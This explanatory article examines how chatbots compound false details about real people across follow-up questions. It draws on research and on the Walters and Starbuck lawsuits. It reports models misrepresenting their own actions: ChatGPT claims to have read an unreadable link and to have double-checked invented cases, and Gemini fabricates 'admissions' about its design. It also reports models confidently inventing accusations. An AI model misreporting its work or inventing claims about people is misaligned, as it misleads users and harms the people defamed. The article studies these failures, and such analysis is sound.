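# How Language Models Compound Invented Details About Real People When Asked Follow-Up Questions

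## What does it mean for an invented biography to compound?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will write fluently about almost anyone a user names, including people they have little or no information about, and some of what they write is false. A user who believes a false statement is likely to ask for more, and the next answer may add a date, an employer or a motive based on the first mistake. An invented biography compounds when answers to follow-up questions add false claims about the person, replace earlier ones with more serious ones, or repeat them more confidently.

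Imagine a circuit judge in the north of England named Ilse Tarrowby, who has a single law degree, from Leeds, and hardly any presence online. A user asks a chatbot who she is, and it answers that she is a circuit judge in the north of England who studied at the University of Bristol. The user asks what degree she took there, and the chatbot says it was a doctorate in law. Asked for the year and the thesis supervisor, it gives 1991 and Professor Edmund Harle. When the user asks for its source, it names a profile in a legal magazine. The doctorate, the professor and the profile are all invented.

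Such statements are usually called hallucinations. Confabulation is a narrower term for a fluent, specific and false statement that a model produces where it lacks the knowledge. Neurologists and psychiatrists use the word for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" partly because, as *Confabulation* (2024) notes, "hallucination" suggests that the software has sensory experiences. Definitions vary. The US standards agency, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies "confabulation" to any false content that a system presents confidently, whatever the cause. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve it for errors that persist however the question is reworded, and they call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion".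 By their test, a chatbot that says "Bristol" but answers "Leeds" when the user rephrases the question had the fact available, so "Bristol" was not a confabulation. The test can give only an upper limit on missing knowledge, because one more rewording might bring out the right answer, though Kim and colleagues found that the labels settle after about ten.

To count false claims, researchers need a unit smaller than the sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, use the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. Factual precision is then the share of an answer's atomic facts that some chosen body of evidence supports. For an answer *y* with the set of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C* such as Wikipedia:

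$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A}$$

The chatbot's first answer about Tarrowby contains three atomic facts, two of them true, so its precision is 67%. Each of the four later answers adds one false fact and scores zero. Over the whole conversation, two of the seven facts are true, or 29%. Precision therefore depends greatly on whether each answer or the whole conversation is scored. Min and colleagues did not have to choose, because they asked for each biography once ("Tell me a bio of...") and asked no follow-up questions.

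One of their results still comes close to compounding. Their annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and for the two models without a search engine this nearly always meant that the fact depended on an earlier unsupported one, much as Professor Harle depends on the doctorate. Annotators gave this label to 14.0% of the facts from InstructGPT and 8.3% of those from ChatGPT, both early OpenAI models. The arithmetic of the published scores shows that these facts count against the model.

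The measure is still in use, for example in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, but it still has two limits. First, it doesn't penalize omissions, so a chatbot that said only "Tarrowby is a circuit judge" would score 100%. Second, an "unsupported" claim isn't necessarily false. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked 366 first-person entries that a chatbot had drafted about her own life against her records. The records confirmed the scene in 12 entries and contradicted it in 19. Another 227 entries placed an apparently invented scene among real employers, places or acquaintances, and the remaining 108 had no connection to the records. Some of those scenes may have happened without being recorded. Another language model assigned most of these labels, and later raters often disagreed about which of the last two groups an entry belonged in. Min and colleagues avoided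 part of this difficulty by choosing people with Wikipedia pages, which someone like Tarrowby would probably not have.

The user's wording can also carry an invented detail forward. "Who supervised the thesis?" takes for granted that there was a thesis, which linguists call a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that presuppositions survive inside questions. For example, somebody who asks whether it was the knave who stole the tarts still assumes that the tarts were stolen. In the same way, the user repeats the claim about a doctorate without asserting it. To reject that claim, the chatbot has to say that there was no thesis instead of answering the question as asked.

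### What the model reads before each answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the sequence so far. The system draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as this procedure inside a turn-taking system, where the user's text and the model's text alternate in a single growing sequence. The model normally takes this whole transcript as input for each new answer, including its own earlier answers.

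The companies' documentation for developers confirms this. OpenAI treats each request as independent, so either the developer or OpenAI's servers must supply the earlier answers again. Anthropic's *Context windows* likewise describes each answer as part of the input to the next turn. The system keeps earlier turns in full, but in very long conversations it may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary.

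A guess looks the same in the transcript as a well-founded answer. Suppose the model gave Bristol a probability of 15%, Durham 12% and Leeds 10%, and spread the rest over dozens of other universities. Once the system has drawn "Bristol", the transcript contains the word and no trace of the odds, exactly as if the probability had been 99%. A label does mark the words as the assistant's, but it identifies only the speaker. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, the system presumes that text under this label came from the model, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* allows developers to write such text themselves. (This is convenient for experimenters, who can plant a false claim among the model's own answers and see what follows.)

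A model's doubt can carry over to the next turn if the answer contains a hedge, such as "I believe it was Bristol". It can also survive in the private reasoning that many recent models write before they answer, if the system keeps that reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which the visible answers carry over without the reasoning, though OpenAI offers an option to keep it for models that support this. Anthropic keeps reasoning by default for its newer models and strips it for older ones.

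Whether the system keeps a model's reasoning could matter quite a lot. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) read 240 cases in which two reasoning models had endorsed a false claim. The reasoning included expressions of uncertainty in 57% of them, and most of those still ended in a confident wrong answer. If the system discards the reasoning, only the confident answer remains for the model to read.

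The model also makes up the later details as it answers, rather than retrieving ones it had already settled on. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" does not choose one unless it writes the object down in hidden notes. It generates each yes or no to fit the answers already given, and if the player has it regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Professor Harle was presumably invented in the same way, so regenerating that answer may produce a different professor who is just as compatible with Bristol, law and 1991.

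### Four things a follow-up can produce

By the time the user asks about the supervisor, the conversation contains three false claims: Bristol, the doctorate and the year. The chatbot could respond in four ways.

| Outcome | Possible answer to "Who supervised the thesis?" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "She took her doctorate at Bristol in 1991." | No new claim |
| Elaboration | "Professor Edmund Harle." | One more false claim |
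| Contradiction | "Her doctorate was from Durham." | A new claim that clashes with an old one, and no comment on the clash |
| Retraction | "I was wrong to say she had a doctorate." | The model withdraws a claim |

A model retracts a statement when it acknowledges that the statement was wrong, whether or not it then gives the right answer. A chatbot that first said a woman studied at Bristol and later answers "She studied at Leeds", without mentioning Bristol, has contradicted itself but has not retracted its earlier answer, even though Leeds is correct. The user has no guidance on which answer to believe. NIST counts contradictions of earlier statements in the same conversation as a form of confabulation, which seems too broad here because the later statement is true.

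Retractions can also be partial. A chatbot may withdraw its claim about the professor but keep its claim about the doctorate. A count of retractions would then go up even though most of the invented biography remains.

Other retractions, like "there may be some confusion about her exact credentials", are so soft that it is hard to say whether they count. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers a related problem, how models respond to false statements by users. It gave seven models requests for reading or search terms that contained false statements drawn from exam questions, in five languages. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses, but 29.4% of all responses mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. A study with 300 people suggested that such mixtures may leave the false belief in place. These false statements came from users and were not about biographies,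 but anyone who scores retractions will still need a rule for ambiguous answers.

### More claims, worse claims, firmer claims

Growth in the number of false claims is the easiest kind to measure. In the Tarrowby conversation, the count goes from one to five. Seriousness needs a separate judgement, because factual precision gives every atomic fact the same weight. If the user had asked why Tarrowby left private practice, and the chatbot had said it was because of a disciplinary finding, the count would have risen by only one, but she would have minded that claim more than the other five together. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are, and a count of false claims covers, at best, the likelihood.

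An invented biography can be stated more confidently without gaining any new claims. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so anyone can check for confidence by reading the wording. By that standard, confidence rises when "she may have studied at Bristol" becomes "she studied at Bristol". The standard is all-or-nothing, so it misses a shift from plain to emphatic wording. It also misses the effect of the magazine profile in the Tarrowby conversation, a single false claim that seems to give the reader grounds to believe the other four.

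### Three explanations

Professor Harle may be a result of commitment, where the model keeps to Bristol and the doctorate because they appear in the transcript as its own words. The term describes a behaviour and implies no motive. Developers train language models to continue text in ways that fit what came before, and after a doctorate a supervisor fits better than a denial. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this idea with the common view that models err only because they lack knowledge. It uses "snowballing" for cases where a model makes further false claims to fit an earlier one, yet rejects those claims in a fresh session, where it cannot see its earlier answers. It reports snowballing in two models on yes-or-no puzzles. If commitment explains the Tarrowby case, deleting the chatbot's earlier answers, or attributing them to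 somebody else, should make an invented supervisor less likely.

A simpler explanation is that the model lacks knowledge, in which case no answer needs to influence the next. The model has no reliable information about Tarrowby, so it guesses at each of the five questions. Even for a famous person, the well-known facts eventually run out. This idea, called facts exhaustion, is relevant to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which uses biographies of 100 to 500 words. If missing knowledge is the cause, asking each question in a fresh session should produce about as many falsehoods, but they would be less consistent with one another. The answer might be Durham in one session and Bristol in another. Much of the existing evidence is compatible with both accounts. Min and colleagues found that precision drops towards the end of a biography, and they suggested two likely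 reasons. Facts that come early, such as nationality and profession, are more common in the training data, and early errors may also raise the chance of later ones, which researchers call error propagation.

The question "Who supervised her thesis?" presupposes a thesis even in a fresh session, which complicates the comparison because the model may be accepting that presupposition. People constantly adjust to what a speaker takes for granted, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accommodation, and a model that has learned from human conversation may do something similar. Sathyanathan and colleagues put roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge to several models, in wordings that ran from neutral to insistent. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% when the user demanded a written piece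 with evidence for the claim. These were single questions with no earlier turns, so the models had no previous statements of their own to defend. If the same thing happens with Tarrowby, a model should name a professor just as readily when a stranger opens a new conversation by asking who supervised her thesis, and less often when the stranger asks whether she wrote one. In an ordinary follow-up, the user has learned of the doctorate from the chatbot, so it appears both in the model's earlier answer and in the user's question. An experiment has to vary the two separately to tell commitment from accommodation.

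## What happened in recorded conversations about real people?

Few conversations like the Tarrowby one become public. Some do through lawsuits, when the parties file the logs, or the parts that help their case, as evidence. One detailed record comes from Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia defamation case about what ChatGPT wrote on 3 May 2023. The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows on gun rights. The user was Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edits a gun-rights website and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade.

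Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board included Riehl, had just sued Washington State's attorney general over his office's investigations of the group. Walters was not a party, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with missing money.

### How a link became an accusation

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites the log row by row. Riehl first pasted sections of the legal complaint into ChatGPT, which correctly summarized them as claims against the attorney general. He then closed that conversation, started a new one and gave ChatGPT the complaint's web address instead of its text. He was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not open links and had little knowledge of events after 2021. Within a second, it answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents, and suggested consulting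 a lawyer.

Riehl sent the address again without comment. ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. Riehl asked whether it could read the document and sent the address a third time. ChatGPT said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

The address contained the foundation's domain, the year and month, and the word "Complaint". That was enough to guess that somebody had filed a complaint involving the foundation, but not what the complaint alleged. The first false answer also contradicted the refusal ChatGPT had just given, which was accurate and still in the transcript. ChatGPT abandoned that refusal as soon as Riehl repeated the request, so any influence its earlier words had on its later answers was too weak here to preserve a correct one.

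Riehl next asked for the paragraph about Walters. *Amended Complaint* (Walters, 2023) reproduces the answer, which correctly placed him in Georgia but falsely said he had been the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer since at least 2012. It accused him of embezzling funds and manipulating records to hide the theft. Riehl then asked for the entire complaint, and ChatGPT wrote one with a case number, a section on jurisdiction, two legal claims and a list of remedies. It added that Walters had spent the foundation's money on vacations, gifts and clothing, and that the losses exceeded $5 million. The text broke off partway through the remedies, so Riehl asked ChatGPT to complete the section. The finished list included punitive damages and legal fees. When Riehl looked up the case number, he found an unrelated case.

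The full complaint repeats word for word the paragraph that ChatGPT had already supplied, which is hard to explain unless the model was drawing on the transcript. But ChatGPT may just have been following the request, since anyone who asks for a whole document after seeing one paragraph of it will expect that paragraph to be included, so the repetition isn't quite evidence of commitment. It doesn't establish snowballing either, because neither side describes anyone asking in a new conversation whether Walters had ever been the foundation's treasurer.

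The next day, Riehl and Walters each typed Riehl's messages into ChatGPT again, hoping to get the same result. According to an earlier motion by OpenAI (2023), ChatGPT again said that it could not open the link, both men pressed on, and each got an invented lawsuit. The two lawsuits were different, and neither mentioned Walters. Two attempts are not many, but they suggest that an unreadable link and a persistent user were enough to produce an invented lawsuit, and that chance played a large part in who was in it.

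On 3 May, by contrast, the model kept naming Walters as the defendant in the paragraph, the full complaint and an answer about two hours later. Commitment would explain this, but so would Riehl's questions. Asking for "the paragraph about Walters" assumes that one exists, so his name was in both the model's answer and Riehl's request.

### Where ChatGPT held back

Not every follow-up produced more detail. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes timestamped exchanges from Riehl's session with ChatGPT. About half an hour in, Riehl asked for news reports of the case, and ChatGPT replied that it had no access to current news. When he asked what was in its database, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information about any reports. It did not invent an article like the magazine profile in the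 Tarrowby conversation. Some ten minutes later, it declined to list the other files in the same web folder or to give other web addresses that mentioned the invented case number.

ChatGPT retracted nothing in these answers. The one about its September 2021 cutoff should have cast doubt on the whole story, since training data that ended then could not have included a complaint from 2023. But ChatGPT told Riehl that news reports might have appeared since then and suggested that he search for them. When it declined to list the files, it also said it could analyze files publicly accessible on the internet, which contradicted its first answer and would have made the false summary more believable.

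ChatGPT elaborated when Riehl asked for text it could compose, such as a summary, a paragraph or a legal document, but declined when he asked for search results. Its training may have taught it a stock reply to requests that obviously needed internet access, since several of these refusals open with the same phrase about being "an AI language model". But reading a link also obviously needs internet access, and ChatGPT kept up that refusal for only one turn.

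Riehl telephoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff in the invented case, who told him that the whole thing was made up. Just after six o'clock, Riehl returned to the conversation and asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real, and then why its answer had nothing to do with the document. ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters. Riehl told it that this was false, and later that its description did not match the real document. Neither side's account of the session quotes the replies to these last two messages, so those accounts don't show whether ChatGPT ever retracted the accusation.

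Something similar happened to a New York lawyer in Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury case, though ChatGPT invented court decisions rather than facts about somebody's life. He asked it for cases that would help his client, then asked whether one of them, called Varghese, was real, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, it apologized for the confusion, said it had double-checked, and said the case was in two well-known legal databases. It also said the other cases he asked about were real. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The lawyer's questions had led ChatGPT to repeat the false claim more firmly and support it with a check that never happened. But the model presumably had no more information about Varghese when it answered them than when it invented the case, and only controlled experiments can separate the effect of that lack of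 information from a tendency to stick to its earlier answers.

### Two accounts of one session

The parties in Walters v. OpenAI emphasized different parts of the conversation. Walters's amended complaint describes the request for a summary and then the accusation, omitting the refusal between them. It alleges that when Riehl questioned ChatGPT's statements, it insisted they were accurate. OpenAI describes the refusals and warnings in detail, accuses Riehl of pushing past them, and mentions the invented complaint text only for its case number.

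OpenAI and Walters also disagreed about what the warnings meant. OpenAI argued that the answers could not be read as fact because a line below the text box said that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that the same warnings proved OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true.

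Riehl's evidence mostly helped OpenAI. He knew Walters personally and had seen ChatGPT make things up before. He testified that he immediately recognized that the first summary was wrong, and that he knew Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. However, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public, which would explain why he asked about the web folder.

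In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. The first was that the answers had no defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, a statement has defamatory meaning only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. Cason held that nobody in Riehl's position could have done so, partly because ChatGPT had told him it could not access the internet. Riehl also did not believe the accusation.

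The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault, according to the order quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Cason would not treat releasing a model that sometimes errs as negligent in itself, because the developer would then be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She also classed Walters as a public figure for the purposes of this dispute, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had not rebutted the testimony of OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce errors.

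The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could claim punitive damages. None of the grounds depended on why ChatGPT had kept adding detail, so the judgment doesn't help choose between the explanations.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker, journalist and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* alleges that Google's chatbots had been inventing details about him for about two years, including serious crimes, a criminal record and a former wife. Google has not argued that the statements were true, but no court has yet established who typed what or exactly what the chatbots answered.

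ChatGPT had declined to give Riehl any news reports, but Google's systems allegedly gave Starbuck many invented ones. In December 2023 Starbuck asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for the sources of a claim linking him to a white supremacist. He says it listed newspaper articles, videos, social media posts and two books, all of them made up. Later answers allegedly credited invented articles to real journalists and cited court and police records that do not exist.

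Several of the alleged exchanges resemble the Tarrowby conversation. In August 2025 Gemma, a model that Google offers to developers, cited a magazine article that did not exist. It described specific acts of violence when asked to elaborate, and gave a number when asked how many victims there were. In October Gemini, Bard's successor, was discussing a group of supposed accusers when a user asked how old they were, and its answer made the alleged offence more serious. The questions about the number of victims and the accusers' ages, like Riehl's request for the paragraph, were worded as if the earlier claim were true.

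Gemma also allegedly retracted one accusation in part. When a user pressed it about the claim, it wrote that it had fabricated it and called this unacceptable, but in the same answer it wrote that the women, who were also imaginary, had really complained about something else. Starbuck says that Gemma then went back to making accusations of the original kind, though he doesn't specify whether this happened in the same conversation.

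In September, according to the complaint, Gemini's responses began attributing these statements to a bias that Google had deliberately built in to damage its executives' political opponents. The responses also included a figure of 2,843,917 for the number of people who had received false statements about Starbuck. Later responses added that Google's motive was to silence a critic.

These answers, which Starbuck presents as admissions, look more like further elaboration. Neither Gemini's training data nor the transcript would normally include a count of the people who had read a particular falsehood, or a record of what executives privately intended. A model asked why it said something can invent an answer, as it can with any other follow-up question. The complaint itself gives a reason to distrust such confessions, because it alleges that in 2023 Bard admitted lying about Starbuck and added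 that Google had apologized to him, which he says never happened.

Google replied that the outputs came from misuse of its developer tools and that Starbuck had not disclosed the prompts. The missing prompts are a problem because a false accusation in response to "Who is Robby Starbuck?" would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the model than the same accusation after twenty leading questions. The complaint usually gives only a paraphrase of the question, if that. But Starbuck alleges that a third party submitted some of the queries, and that two people approached him about things they had read. One of them said that a member of her mothers' group had pulled up a biography of him from Google's AI while the group was deciding whether to support his business causes. If that is right, at least one false biography reached people who were not trying to get the model to produce false claims.

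In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably succeed if the factual allegations are true. Adams therefore would not assume that manipulative prompts had produced Gemini's supposed admissions, and left open the possibility that the admissions correctly described how Google designed it. The ruling is procedural and doesn't make the admissions more credible as evidence about how Gemini works.

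Google had relied on the Walters judgment. Adams found it a poor comparison because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including what the warnings said and what Riehl had believed. In the Delaware case, the court did not yet know which warnings Google had displayed, or to whom. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck also alleged that he had notified Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements he was suing over, whereas Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the output in advance. The ruling allowed the case to go on to discovery, where each side can demand documents from the other and the prompts may be disclosed.

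### When no transcript connects the answers

In Starbuck's complaint, the invented magazine article appears in output from Gemma in August and from Gemini in October. Its supposed contents varied considerably, as did the names of the accusers and the nonexistent former wife. If these were separate conversations, as the dates and the change of model suggest, Gemini did not produce the article to support an earlier answer of its own. A recurring theme with shifting details is roughly what one would expect if models with similar learned associations were guessing each time.

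Keene v. Google is a clearer example, because the complaint alleges that false statements recurred across separate searches. No transcript carried the statements from one search to the next, so commitment to earlier answers cannot explain the repetition. The cause may be what the model learned in training, the pages the search retrieved, or similarly worded queries. This may be worse for the person than a single bad conversation, since many users could independently get the same falsehood. But it differs from an invented biography that grows under questioning. The accusation against Walters, by contrast, grew quickly within one conversation and did not reappear in two others.

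### What lawsuits leave out

All of these cases reached court because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often follow-up questions make an invented biography worse. People don't sue when a chatbot says it doesn't know, and few would sue if it credited them with a doctorate they never earned. People with the means and publicity to bring a case are also overrepresented in lawsuits. Walters told the court that his programme drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, and Starbuck is also a public figure. A model would have much less information about somebody like Ilse Tarrowby, so it might be more likely to invent details about them, and they might never find out.

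The evidence that reaches court is often incomplete. Even in the Walters case, parts of the record were sealed until *Walters Unsealing Order* (Cason, 2025) opened them less than a month before the judgment. Starbuck mostly describes answers without the conversation around them, so it is impossible to tell how much the user's wording contributed.

More importantly for the question of cause, nobody in these cases compared otherwise identical conversations with and without ChatGPT's first accusation against Walters. The attempts on 4 May repeated Riehl's messages from the beginning, so they could show that the accusation was unstable, but not what ChatGPT would have written about Walters if Riehl had asked for the paragraph without an earlier answer in the conversation.

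## Why does a model invent details about some people and not others?

An invented biography starts with one false answer, which models are much more likely to give about some people than others. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, seems to be one of the people at higher risk. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

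They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each invented a different one. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but the wrong year. DeepSeek's chatbot named Harvard, and Meta's Llama named MIT. These were single questions, so the errors didn't depend on earlier answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents, which produces a "base model". In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it behaves like an assistant.

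Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every document is accurate. They start with an easier task, sorting true statements from plausible false ones. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would sort well this way, so a model that sorts badly must generate falsehoods, at a rate of roughly twice its sorting error rate or more.

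Birthdays don't follow a pattern as spelling mostly does, so nothing a model learns about other people will help it with the birthday of somebody it has never read about. To estimate how often a model will be asked about such a birthday, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of similar questions will be about birthdays that don't appear at all, and a base model should get at least that share wrong.

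The full result subtracts some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and it is usually small after pretraining. If *s* is 20%, *N* is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 19%. With only a million examples the third term is much larger, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

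A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. But the documents it learns from usually give a date when they discuss a birthday, so a model that never gave a date would be bad at predicting those documents. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never make these errors.

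This explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong. It appears in many documents, while a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. But the minimum error rate is an average over many questions, so it can't predict what a model will write about any one person. It also assumes that facts are unrelated to each other, which is true of birthdays but less so of other biographical details. A model that has read only that Ilse Tarrowby is a judge in the north of England can guess, probably correctly, that she is British and has studied law. It has no such basis for guessing who supervised any thesis she wrote. A model can therefore describe someone accurately in general terms when it would be nearly impossible for it to get the details right, and follow-up questions tend to be about details.

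### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Since guessing can only help the score, a developer who wants a high one has reason to prefer a model that always guesses. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

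They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

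$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.75.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, usual marking | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +0.15 | −2.40 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

The first row could be the chatbot's guess that Tarrowby studied at Bristol. This guess is worth making under the usual marking, because it might be right and loses no marks if it is wrong, but it is a very bad bet under the proposed rule.

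OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The usual marking counts only correct answers, so o4-mini scores two points higher. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. Either model would have scored zero, and so done better, by abstaining from every question.

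The example shows that the usual marking can favour a model that makes almost three times as many errors. It doesn't show that the marking caused o4-mini to guess, and there is some evidence that it can't be the whole explanation. In an exchange of safety tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more errors. Anthropic presumably cared about the same public tests as everybody else, so developers seem to have considerable freedom over how much their models guess. (Caution didn't make the Claude models reliable, as their accuracy was still low when they did answer.)

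Newer models don't always guess less. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another of its models, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A confident answer like this is especially unhelpful at the start of a conversation, because the user has no reason to doubt it before asking for more.

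Some tests now penalize guessing. AA-Omniscience, for example, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. According to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored −4% on this test, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, scored +2%.

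### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has information about the person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, and similar results in a Llama model. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the rest.

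Ferrando and colleagues then looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into many "directions", only a few of which are active at a time. For each direction, they compared how often it was active at the end of known and unknown names. Some directions were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of them distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. For example, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

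Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. Google had trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions that it lacks the information to answer. The researchers gave it 100 questions about unknown names while strengthening one direction or the other, a technique called steering. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the smallest model declined almost every question. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this steering it invented an answer.

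The signal added during steering was about twice as large as the model's normal activations at that point, so the experiment shows what the directions can do, but not how much they do in ordinary use. A second test gives stronger evidence about ordinary use. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

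The "unknown" direction also seems to interfere with recall. When a model retrieves a fact about a name, some components combine the parts of the name, and later ones extract the relevant facts and move them to where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made those later components pay less attention to the name. Ferrando and colleagues had found the directions in the base model, before any chat training, so post-training apparently taught the chat model to decline based on a familiarity signal that already existed.

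The familiarity signal responds to a person's name, whether or not the model knows the particular fact requested. Under this experiment's definition, a model that got a player's team and birthplace right could count as knowing the player even if it had no other information about him. Somebody like Tarrowby might therefore be most at risk of having details invented about her. If her name appears in a few court listings, it might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model has read nothing about her education. The signal also wouldn't change as the questions became more obscure, since her name stays the same. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded partly known names.

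This explanation fits some of the cases. Kalai is well known among computer scientists but not famous, and models that could not correctly name his dissertation invented a title. ChatGPT correctly placed Mark Walters in Georgia but invented his job at the foundation, so it probably had some information about him. But nobody has published the internal activations behind either answer.

### Lesser-known works and invented ones

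If partial familiarity is the problem, models should make more errors about obscure things that exist than about things that don't. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLUHARD*, as a supplement to a larger study of conversations. They wrote 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, half the questions were about real but lesser-known items, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half were about invented artworks and papers. Both halves used the same templates, so that only the existence of the item would differ.

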